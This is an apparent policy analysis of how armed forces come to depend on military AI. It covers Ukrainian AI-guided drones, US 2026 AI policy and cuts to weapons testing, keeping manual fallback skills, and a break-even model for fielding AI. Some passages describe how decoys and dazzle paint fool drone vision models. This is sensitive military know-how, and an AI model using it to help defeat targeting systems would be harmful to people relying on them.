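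Both armies also use decoys such as inflatable tanks. If a pilot mistakes one for a real tank and locks on, the software will guide the drone to the decoy. A pilot could make the same mistake without AI, but some systems also correct the pilot's aim. The pilot who hit the supposed tank told Reuters reporters Pavlov and Hunder that if he marked a spot away from a car, the software would adjust to the car. On a crowded road it could presumably choose the wrong car.

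In mid-2026, Russia began painting trucks with bold white stripes and swirls. In *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, 2026), Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, explains that the painted trucks no longer look like the images used to train the AI. He expects any one pattern to work only briefly, until developers retrain the AI on thousands of pictures of painted trucks. In *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, Newdick (2026) writes that the paint is probably meant to stop drones from finding the trucks, not to make drones lose trucks they have already locked onto. It isn't clear how well the paint works, and it makes the trucks easier for a human pilot to spot than green ones.

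### Why a failure does limited damage

If the guidance stopped working, pilots could go back to steering all the way to the target. They already fly most of each mission by hand, and at the end of 2025 drones under full human control were still far more common than AI-guided ones. Jajcay's unit would have returned to its original hit rate of 43%. The wasted modules would have added perhaps a fifth to the cost of each flight, about $500.

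The guidance also runs on the drone itself, so no supplier or government can interrupt it by cutting off a server. But it doesn't replace the connection a pilot needs to get the drone to the target area. The Starshield speed limits of October 2026 still hampered Ukraine's attacks, although many of its longer-range drones could by then steer themselves over the last stretch of the flight.

When the software makes a mistake, the unit usually loses one drone. Mistakes are also fairly easy to notice, because units often have a second drone watching. At the warehouse, the crew saw the result live. A targeting platform such as Maven, by contrast, can repeat the same error across a whole campaign before anyone finds it. A single drone can still kill the wrong people, and that is just as serious when the drone is cheap.

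### How Ukraine could lose this advantage

Ukraine could lose its manual flying skills by cutting pilot training. Soldiers can learn to use the AI guidance in 30 minutes to a day, while the basic FPV piloting course takes about five weeks. According to CSIS, drone schools still teach both, but an army short of people might be tempted to drop most of the longer course. If the guidance then failed, its pilots might hit only 10% of their targets, like the new pilots in the Ukrainian official's estimate. A unit like Jajcay's, which never had the guidance, would hit about four times as many.

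Even experienced pilots could lose some skill. They would still fly to the target area by hand, but they would get less practice at the final approach, which is especially hard when the target is moving. The airline pilots in the NASA simulator likewise struggled most with the work they usually left to the computer.

Buying fewer drones because they are guided could weaken an army just as much. CSIS reports that a guided strike often takes one or two drones, compared with eight or nine without guidance. Suppose an army expects to attack 100 targets and buys 150 guided drones instead of 850 ordinary ones. If the enemy then defeats the guidance, the 150 drones will hit only about 18 targets, even with well-trained pilots. An army that never had guidance would have 850 drones and could hit all 100. The first army could avoid this by spending some of its savings on extra drones.

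One trick could also defeat much of a drone fleet if every drone used the same AI model. Ukraine has some protection because it uses dozens of different guidance systems. But CSIS found that Ukrainian engineers often build on open-source vision models, so systems from different companies may share weaknesses. The Hornet drone is a bigger concern because thousands may run the same software. If a new paint pattern hid trucks from one Hornet, it would probably hide them from the rest until they received a software update.

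The Fourth Law wants to automate the whole flight, so a pilot only has to launch the drone and mark a point on a map. That would protect the drone from jamming throughout the flight, but pilots would lose the daily practice that now makes manual flying a good fallback.

### Comparing AI with the alternatives

The invented headquarters' neighbour had 100 practised people and a manual method that always worked. Real forces without AI may be much less secure. Jajcay's unit, for example, flew without AI guidance and lost nearly a third of its flights to enemy jamming. A commander deciding whether to adopt AI guidance has to compare its failures with those of the radio link, which also fails under attack.

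AI-guided drones have alternatives besides radio-controlled ones. Some pilots steer through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone and can't be jammed. The cable can snag, and 10 kilometres of it roughly doubles the drone's cost. For much of what Jajcay's unit did, the main alternative to an AI-guided drone was a mortar, and he would rather give troops more of those. A mortar shell costs less than $100 and works in the dark, in bad weather and under jamming. He couldn't remember his unit ever hitting a target beyond mortar range, and another weapon had already hit most of its targets.

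Mortars and drones guided by fibre-optic cable cannot reach a supply truck 150 kilometres behind the front, and jamming can throw off GPS-guided weapons. At that distance, AI guidance may be the least fragile method that Ukraine can afford to use in large numbers.

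## The case for fielding early: US military AI policy in 2026

Ukraine's drone units adopted AI guidance because jamming was already bringing down their drones, whereas the United States is adopting AI across its military mainly because its leaders think a rival will gain an advantage if they wait. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out this policy in a January 2026 strategy, and President Trump added a memorandum in June. Their case for speed is serious, but in the public texts neither man tells units to practise fighting without AI, and Hegseth has cut the office that oversees weapons testing.

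### Hegseth's January strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Pentagon, issued the strategy on 9 January. In it, Hegseth describes military AI as a race and orders the services to become an "AI-first" force. He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He seems to mean that an AI system that doesn't always do what its users want is better than one that arrives late.

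Hegseth wants troops to have the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and his strategy makes this a main criterion for Pentagon purchases of models. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that Congress hasn't written into law. The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers", along with contracting, hiring and security approvals. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon now treats such barriers as "operational risks". He reasons that a slow test also endangers troops if it keeps a useful system from them.

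Hegseth orders the services to field AI rapidly and use it more widely. At the same time, he tells them to redesign their workflows, tactics and operational concepts as if today's AI had existed when they first drew them up.

The public text contains no instruction to keep a fallback, and two of its incentives discourage keeping one. Exercises that don't "meaningfully incorporate" AI go to the Pentagon's budget analysts, who may change their funding. An exercise that starts with AI and loses it halfway through would presumably pass, but a purely manual one might not. Decisions about which AI tools to fund or retire will depend mainly on how much people use them and how much they help missions, and a backup model kept for emergencies would get little use. But Hegseth also requires systems with interchangeable parts, so that another company can replace a component without the main contractor's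 help, which should make it easier to replace a model that fails.

### Trump's June memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed of adoption. That is fair, but the memorandum contains much more about reliability than the January strategy does.

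Agencies must make sure their AI is robust, meaning it maintains a level of performance even outside its intended operating conditions. They must also make sure no supplier or enemy can disable, degrade or secretly alter a system that troops depend on. A contract may be enough to stop a supplier from doing this, but not an enemy. Trump gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. They may keep the methods secret, so outsiders can't easily tell whether they met the deadline.

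Most of these measures are meant to prevent failures. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" to include recovery from malfunctions and attacks, but the term doesn't appear again in the public text. A new training curriculum will teach staff how to use AI and what its limitations are, but the memorandum doesn't mention teaching them to work without it. Trump also ordered a classified annex, and the January strategy has one, so secret instructions may cover this.

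Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum provides no money for assurance (making sure that AI is reliable and controllable) and makes no office responsible for it. The 30-day target, which they attribute to the memorandum, comes from the January strategy. The public text of Trump's memorandum calls for the most advanced models "without delay" but sets no number of days.

### Why speed might matter

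Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, makes the simplest argument in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*: "Speed defines victory in the AI era." If a rival can find and strike targets much faster, the slower force may lose its aircraft and headquarters before it can respond.

Delay also leaves troops without tools that already work. Kreps (2025) writes in *AI on the Frontline* that laser-guided bombs were technically ready long before the US military used them widely. Long tests, disputes between the services and slow changes in doctrine delayed their adoption.

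These are better arguments for adopting AI than for adopting each new model within 30 days. A headquarters gains a great deal by switching from manual searching to Maven, while getting its next model after 30 days instead of 90 gains it two months of improvement. Models are improving so fast that two months can matter. But if the United States is already ahead, as Hegseth says it is, it can probably use some of that time for testing and stay ahead. Kane and Chaudhry think the advantage goes to the military that integrates a capability most broadly, not necessarily to the one that gets it first.

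Another argument for fielding early is that units learn by using a system. Hegseth wants to put AI in operators' hands and get their feedback within days. Kreps describes how this worked with Ukraine's military platform Delta, whose developers sent out updates within days while units were using it in combat. But she warns that fast deployment leaves less time for training, so operators rehearse fewer situations and may never practise under jamming or deception. Exercises can make a system look readier than it is if they lack the pressure of a real enemy. Unlike Delta's users, a unit that uses AI only in peacetime will learn about its everyday faults but not much about what an enemy could do to it.

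Long reviews can also mean that a model is outdated by the time it is approved. If security approval takes a year and a company releases a new model every three months, the approved version will be four releases old. Kane and Chaudhry would approve such systems provisionally and keep monitoring them. But they would not relax the separate check on whether a model does what its supplier claims, because a model that is safe to put on the network can still misidentify targets.

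If the Pentagon could install a new model in 30 days, instead of the seven months it took to replace Claude, it would also depend less on any one supplier.

Steckler makes the hardest argument to answer. He writes that a military would have to redesign its doctrine, units, training and supply lines to get the full benefit of autonomous drones, and that starting after a major war has begun might be too late. He is writing mainly about drones and accepts that software alone is simpler to build and spread. He also notes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American air strikes in Iran without bringing strategic success.

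### Who tests the systems

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of whether American weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the director's office and, according to Kane and Chaudhry, allowed seven days to make them. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorized civilian posts before the order and 30 a month later. By January 2026 the number had recovered to 45, about half the original. (Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a cut of nearly 100 posts. That is more than GAO lists in total, so the two figures must count different things.)

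Some teams recovered better than others. The cyber assessment programme fell from ten posts to five but now has nine, which is encouraging for the testing of AI that an enemy might hack. The land warfare team fell from 19 posts to four and now has five.

The office also shortened the list of programmes it oversees, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, which GAO attributed to several factors. Even so, there were about 3.8 programmes for each post in January 2026, up from about three before the staff cuts. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some outside their expertise, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. Staff have a reason to say this after their office has shrunk, but the workload figures support them.

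The Pentagon says the cuts will save money, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026), and GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. But the Office of Senator Warren (2026) complains in a letter to Hegseth that the Pentagon has never given Congress an analysis to justify them. As of May 2026, the testing office had also not submitted a report it owed Congress on the effects of the reorganization, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

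The Barrier Removal Board can't waive testing that the law requires. But Defense News reports that the office's formal mandate doesn't cover the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster route for buying weapons. Staff told GAO that the services might use this route to avoid some tests.

These cuts are stronger evidence about weapons in general than about AI, because the nearly 100 programmes the office dropped weren't necessarily AI programmes. Kane and Chaudhry also say the office hasn't adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months, so even with a full staff it might not have tested Claude's replacements properly.

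No other part of the Pentagon has enough capacity to do so. The office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon relies on benchmarks from the companies that sell the models, and those companies have an obvious interest in good results.

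Congress tried to fill the gap in its defence act for the 2026 financial year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the act orders the Pentagon to create three bodies:

- a team to assess AI models and write common standards for testing them
- a task force to build sandboxes, isolated computing environments where people can try out AI
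- a steering committee on the longer-term development of AI

Kane and Chaudhry reported in August 2026 that all three deadlines had passed and the Pentagon had set up none of the bodies. The Pentagon had also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, so it was behind on fielding AI quickly as well as on testing it. The assessment team's standards aren't due until June 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. If the Pentagon meets its 30-day target, it could put several generations of models into use before then.

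### What has changed since August

At the end of August, Terrill reported that the Pentagon was ending its public reports on weapons testing. Outsiders will now find it harder to learn how weapons perform, and the public may never see a future comparison of Maven with human analysts like the Army's in 2024.

Congress could restore some oversight through the defence bill for 2027. POGO, a group that monitors government, reports that the House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, but a vote to bring the Senate's version to the floor failed. The legislation tracker Bill Sponsor lists a section in the House bill on the testing office's deputy directors, whose senior posts the reorganization eliminated, and one in the Senate bill on an alternative way to test some programmes. A House Armed Services subcommittee draft proposes a central register of test sites and regional testing hubs.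 Congress was still working on the bill in early December.

Some in Congress also want the military to move faster. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the military for being slow to buy new technology and to incorporate the lessons of modern battlefields into its training and doctrine.

Better methods could speed up testing without cutting it back. In December 2025 GAO recommended involving testers in a programme's planning, testing repeatedly as the system develops and collecting user feedback throughout. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. Steckler also wants the Pentagon to modernize testing, and warns that gutting it could discourage troops from adopting AI.

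### Using AI or reorganizing around it

Most of the arguments for speed support using AI, but not necessarily reorganizing around it. Staff can learn a system's strengths and faults while they keep practising the manual method. In the invented headquarters, 20 people with the AI system clear several hundred targets a day whether or not the other 80 have left, so sending the 80 away only saves labour. That saving may be valuable, especially if those people go to a unit that badly needs them, but competition with a rival doesn't by itself justify sending them away.

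Steckler's argument supports reorganization, because some gains appear only when plans change. A division that never plans for more than 100 targets a day gets little from a system that can clear 500. But his argument doesn't require the whole force to change at once. The Army could develop new doctrine with a few divisions now and leave the others staffed as they are until testers have attacked the system and seen what happens.

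Heavy use of AI can by itself lead a force to reorganize, and use is already heavy. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for everyday AI models, reached more than 1.7 million users in about nine months, according to *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026).

Better testing wouldn't stop this and could speed it up. Kane and Chaudhry want more testing partly so that troops will trust AI and use it more widely. Testing makes a failure less likely, but commanders who trust a system will cut more staff and make bolder plans around it, so they have more to lose if it fails. Bainbridge made much the same point about reliable factory automation.

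### Does rivalry make dependence safer?

A capable rival makes it more dangerous to go without AI, but it is also the enemy most likely to make the AI fail. Swarm Forge, a priority project in the January strategy, looks for new ways to fight with and against AI-enabled forces. The Pentagon therefore thinks it may be able to exploit weaknesses in an opponent's AI, and it should expect rivals to look for weaknesses in American AI.

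Fear of falling behind can also weaken a force in peacetime. Tests and manual drills take time and don't help a military get the newest model first, so they are easy to cut. If both sides cut them, both could end up with fast but fragile forces and the reason to strike first that Schneider described.

Rivalry is a good reason to use AI, but a force should still keep its fallback, because it needs one most when an enemy is likely to attack the main system. Missile defence like Patriot's is an exception because people can't do it by hand. For such work, a force would do better to pay for a second system or to avoid plans that depend on stopping every missile.

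## Ways to keep a force able to fight without its AI

No unit has time to practise every task with and without AI, so a force that wants a fallback has to choose which tasks to practise without it. Reid (2026), in *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, calls this drawing a "competence line". She wants commanders to decide which tasks should go to machines, which ones people and machines should share, and which ones soldiers must be able to do unaided. Commanders would then train and assess their soldiers against that list.

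### The competence line in artillery planning

For a headquarters that plans artillery fire, the line might look like this:

| Task | Group | If the AI fails |
|---|---|---|
| Searching hours of drone video for enemy guns | Machine | Soldiers near the front report what they can see, and the unit finds fewer guns |
| Ranking targets and assigning guns to them | Shared | The staff ranks a shorter list by hand |
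| Working out each gun's direction and elevation | Unaided | Crews use charts and printed firing tables |
| Checking for friendly troops and civilians nearby | Unaided | The staff plots positions on a paper map and confirms them by radio |

The soldiers still have to be able to do the third task themselves, even if a computer normally does it. Nobody keeps up the skill of searching all that video, so the commander needs a plan that works with fewer targets.

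Tasks that people share with the AI may need as much training as the ones they do unaided. An officer who can't rank targets without help will struggle to notice a bad ranking. Stenson's *Army embraces AI to speed knowledge to force* describes a test question on Army doctrine that an AI had based on an outdated manual. The user caught the mistake only because they were an expert on the subject.

Retired General James Mingus and Major Zak Daker write for the Modern War Institute that leaders have spent perhaps 80% of their time processing data. They want AI to free most of that time for thinking, but they also expect leaders to master warfighting and step in when the AI crashes. Those aims are compatible only if leaders still assemble the battlefield picture themselves fairly often in training, because that is partly how they learn to recognize a good one.

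A well-drawn competence line protects against deskilling, but it can't make up for the 80 people missing from the invented headquarters.

### How the Navy dropped celestial navigation

The US Navy gave up the manual skill of celestial navigation and later tried to get it back. A sailor uses a sextant to measure the height of the sun or stars above the horizon and then calculates the ship's position. A skilled navigator can get within about 1.5 miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015). By 1995, GPS was accurate to within feet. Reviewers judged the Naval Academy's required course outdated in 1996, and the Academy cut it in 1998 and added lessons on computer navigation.

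The Navy stopped training the fleet in celestial navigation in 2006. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015) gives the same year for the subject's removal from the Naval Academy, so the Academy had probably kept teaching some of it after dropping the full course.

The Navy resumed training ships' navigators in celestial navigation in 2011, and the Naval Academy began teaching it again in 2015, mainly because of the threat of cyberattacks. The Academy restored only three hours, as part of a broader navigation course. Students learned the theory but not how to use a sextant, according to Ocean Navigator, a sailing magazine. One student says in HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* that learning the sextant could take a whole year of classes. Officers at the Navy's Surface Warfare School got 26 hours of classes and sextant practice.

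When the US Navy resumed teaching celestial navigation, it had help from the US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for civilian ships and had taught the subject continuously. One of the academy's instructors shared his materials with the Naval Academy. In gCaptain's *CELNAV US Merchant Marine Cadets Help Navy Knock Rust Off Sextants*, an officer on the destroyer USS Benfold admits to being "pretty rusty" and asks visiting cadets to help the crew try to reach Guam without GPS. An army that forgets how to choose targets by hand will not have this kind of help, because no civilian school teaches that skill.

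### What the USS Essex measured

In February 2022 the amphibious assault ship USS Essex sailed more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to California with the electronic navigation on its bridge switched off. O'Donnell and Chlaupek, who ran the voyage as the Navy's lead navigation instructor and the ship's navigator, describe it in *Ships must practice celestial navigation* (2025). The ship drifted 5 nautical miles off its planned track on the first day, then stayed within 2 miles of it. Near San Diego the crew was consistently plotting its position to within 1 mile. Sailors in another compartment tracked the ship's real position on GPS, with orders to step in if the error reached 10 miles.

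This precise result came from an unusually well-prepared crew. The U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home* explains that the sailors had been practising since the start of the deployment, keeping paper plots across the Pacific in both directions and comparing them with GPS. Even so, the two experts each spent about 18 hours a day on or near the bridge for five days, and cloud twice left the ship without a position for more than 15 hours.

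Navy rules have required daily celestial navigation at sea since 2015, but most crews probably practise much less. When O'Donnell asked more than 1,000 navigation students whether they had ever done it, fewer than half said yes. Most admitted it was the first thing they dropped when paperwork piled up. Some ships do better, and sailors on one aircraft carrier practise every day, according to DVIDS's *Written in the Stars*.

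By mid-2026 the commander of the Navy's surface forces had ordered every ship crossing an ocean to practise celestial navigation, and the navigators' course had grown from five weeks to seven. The U.S. Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet* credits the longer course with a 17% rise in pass rates among enlisted sailors. But the course also covers radar and electronic charts, and passing it doesn't show that a sailor could cross an ocean by the stars a year later. *Determinants of Ship-Handling Proficiency*, a paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, notes a lack of data-focused studies on how Navy mariners develop or maintain their skills.

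### Exercises without AI

Sampson (2026), in *US Army must hone basics of maps, compasses amid tech frenzy*, reported on 3 December that the Army was also putting new emphasis on simple skills for battlefields where soldiers may lose GPS and radio. Michael Hay, the Army psychologist, writes in his article for the Modern War Institute that units should practise for AI that is unavailable, manipulated or wrong, just as they practise with map and compass for when GPS fails.

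AI is easier to take away in training than GPS. Jamming GPS over an American base requires weeks of coordination with civilian regulators, because it could affect aircraft and phones nearby. Switching off a targeting program affects only the people who use it, so a headquarters could do it every month.

An exercise with the AI switched off prepares people only for an outage. To prepare them for wrong output, organizers could secretly add ten false targets to a list of 200 and count how many the staff catches. They would also have to count how many real targets the staff rejects, because the exercise might otherwise train people to distrust everything.

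Regular exercises preserve skills and give planners a measured figure instead of an assumed one. If an exercise shows that the 20 people left in the invented headquarters can handle only 15 targets a day by hand, their division knows what to expect when the AI fails. It may still plan for several hundred, just as the Army kept relying on Patriot's identification equipment after it had failed in exercises. An exercise can also show that a headquarters has too few people, but the force would still have to find more.

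Mark Hagerott, the former Navy officer, goes further in his article for the Dakota Digital Academy. He proposes restoring training in selected skills, including navigation, communication without computers and foreign languages, though he concedes that this might cost more.

### Backup plans in layers

Military units often write a "PACE" plan for their communications, which lists a primary method, an alternate, a contingency and an emergency method. A ship's navigation could follow the same pattern:

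- **Primary:** GPS and an electronic chart.
- **Alternate:** an inertial system, which works out the ship's position by tracking its movement from a known starting point.
- **Contingency:** a sextant and STELLA, a Navy program that does the calculations.
- **Emergency:** a sextant, printed tables and a paper chart.

Each step down depends on less equipment. The third step is valuable because it saves most of the labour without needing a satellite. On the Essex, which did without STELLA, the calculations took three to four hours a day.

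A plan for a headquarters that uses Maven could easily have fewer independent backups than it seems to. Suppose the primary method is Maven with its usual language model, the alternate is Maven with a different model, the contingency is Maven with no language model, and the emergency method is a paper map and a radio. If Maven itself fails, the first three methods all fail, and 20 people have to start using the paper map at once.

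A good layered plan restores redundancy if its methods don't share a weak point and the unit has enough people to use them. The unit also has to practice the methods, because writing them down doesn't maintain the skills. The plan also has to specify when to switch methods, especially if the system is getting worse gradually.

### Several interchangeable models

The Pentagon's agreements with several AI companies protect it against losing one supplier, but they don't maintain its staff's ability to work without AI. They may even weaken that ability, because staff never have to work by hand if a second model takes over within minutes whenever the first one fails.

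A second model is also a poor check on the first if both make the same mistakes, and testers can measure this. Suppose each model gets 10% of 1,000 test cases wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in about ten cases. If both are wrong in 60, the second model would miss 60 of the first model's 100 errors. Testers should include cases that an enemy has tampered with, since two models that make different errors on ordinary images may still misidentify the same decoy.

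People who rely on the same model may also come to think more alike, which makes them less likely to notice what it gets wrong or leaves out, as Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*. Hay adds that people using generative AI tend to produce similar solutions, which would make a unit easier for an enemy to predict. Some officers should therefore reach their own answer before they see the model's.

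A force can also design a system so that less depends on the AI. Britain's Military Aviation Authority notes in *MAA RN 2025/04* (2025) that design choices can make an AI component less critical. The regulator also recommends that early uses of machine learning in aircraft rely on models that stay fixed once in service. This would give crews time to learn a model's faults, but it is hard to combine with the Pentagon's goal of fielding new models within 30 days.

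### Making staff cuts wait

The most direct way to preserve redundancy is to keep the people an AI system would replace until the system has passed tests in which it is attacked. The Mack Institute, a research centre at the Wharton business school, recommends that before the military signs a contract, a team should work out what happens to a unit if an attack disables or corrupts its AI tool. The team would compare a unit that depends on the tool completely, one that depends on it partly and one that doesn't use it.

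A rule on staff cuts could express that test as a minimum number of staff. If the division in the invented example needs at least 60 targets a day to hold its ground after a failure, its headquarters must be able to call on about 60 practised people. It can then release only 40 of its original 100, instead of the 80 it had hoped to. The other 40 could do different work most of the time, as long as they keep practising and stay close enough to return within hours.

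New models arrive every few months, and a pass for one version is weak evidence of how the next will behave under attack, so a strict version of this rule might postpone the cuts forever. But a test of how well people work without any AI stays valid when the model changes. The force could repeat that test once or twice a year and test each new model separately.

Delaying the cut by two years costs 160 years of salary for the 80 people kept on, and other units may need them badly. The rule also doesn't prevent the 80 from losing their skills or a commander from planning around the system's best performance. It is still probably the most valuable of these measures where a cut would be hard to reverse, as it was on the Littoral Combat Ship.

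### What official rules ask for

American and British rules both require some scrutiny of how military AI fails. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to evaluate the consequences of a system's errors and vulnerabilities, and says that tests of a model may include its performance under adversarial attack. Those tests could show that a failure would be disastrous, but a unit would need a separate test to show that it can do the job by hand. The manual also excludes generative AI until test methods mature, so it covers the software that finds objects in Maven's images but not the language models that replaced Claude.

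Britain's main directive, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), uses "must" for what staff are required to do and "should" for what is only recommended. A requirement for a tested fallback would need to use "must" to have much effect. Even then, compliance might take years, because the directive's cover note calls the document an "aiming point" and lets organizations that can't yet comply plan how they will.

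A force could model its tests of manual skills on those used in civilian seafaring. The Massachusetts Maritime Academy's *Assessment OICNW-1-1G* requires a student aboard a ship to measure the height of three stars with a sextant during a single twilight and record the times accurately. Similarly, an artillery staff could be required to plan fire on five targets in an hour with a map, a radio and no AI.

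### Whether the practice is worth the time

Training time is scarce, and practice can get skipped when it competes with other duties, as the navigators' daily sights were. A headquarters could make practice part of its normal work. If one of its 20 people worked by hand each day, in rotation, everyone would practise once every 20 working days, and this would take about 5% of the staff's time. The Essex crew trained similarly when they compared their plots with GPS. Comparing the manual work with the AI's answers would also provide a daily check on the AI, as long as the person working by hand couldn't see those answers first.

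Rarely used skills fade, so an annual exercise is probably too little. The pilots in the 1971 experiment had forgotten many procedures after four months, which suggests practising at least every few months, though targeting may differ from flying. The Essex crew's error on the first day shows that even people in good practice may need a day to adjust when the electronics go off, and an enemy who has planned the failure will attack on that day.

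A manual method can be too slow or too inaccurate to be useful. A position fix that is off by 2 nautical miles is good enough in the middle of the Pacific but not for aiming a missile. Drills are worth the time for tasks where a slower or rougher answer still helps. Processing 20 targets a day by hand may be enough to protect a retreat if the staff picks the right ones, so they should practise choosing targets as well as processing them quickly.

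## When early fielding pays: a worked calculation

A commander can learn from a manual drill how badly the force would fight without its AI. To decide whether the AI is worth having, the commander also needs to estimate how much it adds when it works and how likely it is to fail when it is needed. The calculation in this section combines these estimates, using hypothetical numbers throughout. No armed force appears to have published figures that could replace the hypothetical ones.

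### The break-even chance of failure

Let N be how well a force fights without the system, and W how well it fights when the system works. Let F be how well it fights when the system fails after the force has reorganized around it, and p the chance of a failure when it matters. The average score of the force with the system is

(1 − p) × W + p × F

Fielding pays if this average is above N. When F is below N, that happens only if

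p < (W − N) / (W − F)

The numerator is the strength a force gains from a working system, and the denominator is how much strength it loses when the system stops working.

Suppose that N is 100, W is 140 and F is 40. The limit is then (140 − 100) / (140 − 40), or 0.4. If the system has a 30% chance of failing, the force averages 110 and is better off with it. At 50%, the force averages 90 and is better off without it. If F is at least as high as N, fielding does no harm in this model whatever p is, because the force is no weaker with a failed system than with no system.

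The scores have to measure the value of the work rather than its volume. Suppose the AI in the invented headquarters clears 500 targets a day, against 100 by hand before the staff cut and 20 by hand after it. Putting those counts into the formula gives a limit of 0.83, so fielding the AI would seem worthwhile even if it failed in three battles out of four. But a competent staff working by hand would deal with the most dangerous targets first, and the other 400 are probably worth much less. A W of 140 allows for this. A planner who only counts targets will nearly always conclude that the AI is worth fielding.

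### What a fallback is worth

Keeping a fallback takes time and people away from the AI, so W drops slightly, to 135. In return, F rises to 85.

| Chance of failure | AI without a fallback | AI with a fallback | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 135 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 130 | 130 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 110 | 120 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 110 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 100 | 100 |

The limit rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and the fallback is worth maintaining once p exceeds 0.1. A commander who skips manual drills is therefore betting that the system will work in at least nine battles out of ten. The force with a fallback resembles the digitally enabled force with low vulnerability, which Schneider calls the best case in a paper for CNAS.

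A rival's AI makes it more dangerous for a force to go without its own. If the rival's AI lowers N to 80 and leaves W and F unchanged, the limit for a force without a fallback rises from 0.4 to 0.6. A force with a fallback no longer has a limit, because its F of 85 is now above N.

Assuming that W and F stay the same is generous, though, because a rival with good AI would presumably also do more damage to a force whose own AI had just failed. If the rival takes 20 points off all three scores, the limit goes back to 0.4.

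### Fielding now and reorganizing later

On the day a system arrives, the force still has all its people and skills, so F is 100 and the limit is 1. Suppose F then falls by 10 a year as skills and spare capacity disappear. The limit drops to about 0.57 after three years and 0.4 after six. A force can therefore safely use a system early, even when reorganizing around it that soon would be unsafe.

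If p is 0.5, the system helps the force for the first four years and harms it after that, even though its reliability doesn't change. The force has those four years to finish its tests or build a fallback.

Reorganizing is a separate decision and needs its own comparison. To allow for Steckler's point that some gains require new doctrine and units, suppose the AI raises a force's score to 120 if it keeps its old staff and plans, and to 140 if it reorganizes. If the AI fails, the force scores 100 if it kept them and 40 if it reorganized. Reorganizing thus gains 20 points when the AI works and loses 60 when it doesn't, so it raises the expected score only if p is below 0.25.

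When p is 0.3, the reorganized force averages 110 and the force that adds AI without reorganizing averages 114. Both are stronger than a force without AI, which scores 100. A commander who compared the reorganized force only with a force without AI would approve the reorganization, even though it makes the force weaker.

### How fast the fallback disappears

The loss of 10 points a year is a guess, and published models of skill loss don't narrow it down much. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe how a skill changes with the equation

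dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

H is skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of work people hand to the AI. The first term is learning, which requires practice and goes faster for people who already have some skill (ε is a small allowance for training beginners). The second term is forgetting, at a rate β.

If the AI does all the work, the fitted rates imply that in a year doctors would lose about 65% of their skill at colonoscopy and pilots about 2% of theirs. Each rate rests on a single measurement. The rate for doctors comes from the Polish study, where something other than AI may have caused the fall.

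In this model, people hand over more work as the AI outperforms them, and their resulting loss of skill makes the AI look even better. In the simulations, skill collapses once the AI reaches roughly 85% of expert performance, then recovers very slowly because people with almost no skill learn slowly. Park and his co-authors call the threshold a hypothesis, and nobody has observed such a collapse.

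Dependence can also be hard to reverse in two other models. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) finds that skill loss can lock a population into widespread AI use. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), people decide how much to rely on AI based on short-run results, and small early differences can become permanent. If armed forces work the same way, two units with identical equipment could end up with very different values of F. A force that waited until the fourth year to rebuild its fallback might also be too late.

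Practice without AI slows the decline, but it may take a lot of practice. Park and colleagues simulated people working with an AI at 90% of expert level. Their skill settled at about 0.16 if nobody required them to practise, 0.31 if they worked without the AI one day in five, and 0.53 if they did so two days in five. On these figures, one day in 20 would help little. The simulation may underestimate how much skill a military would keep, because its new arrivals have only the average skill of the people already there, whereas an army can send recruits to a school.

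### An enemy who picks the moment

Suppose a system has been down 2% of the time, or about a week a year. If battles came at random times, p would be 0.02 and the AI would clearly be worth fielding. But an enemy that can disable the system in half its attempts will try on the day of its offensive. On that day p is about 0.5, which no one could have learned from the system's downtime records.

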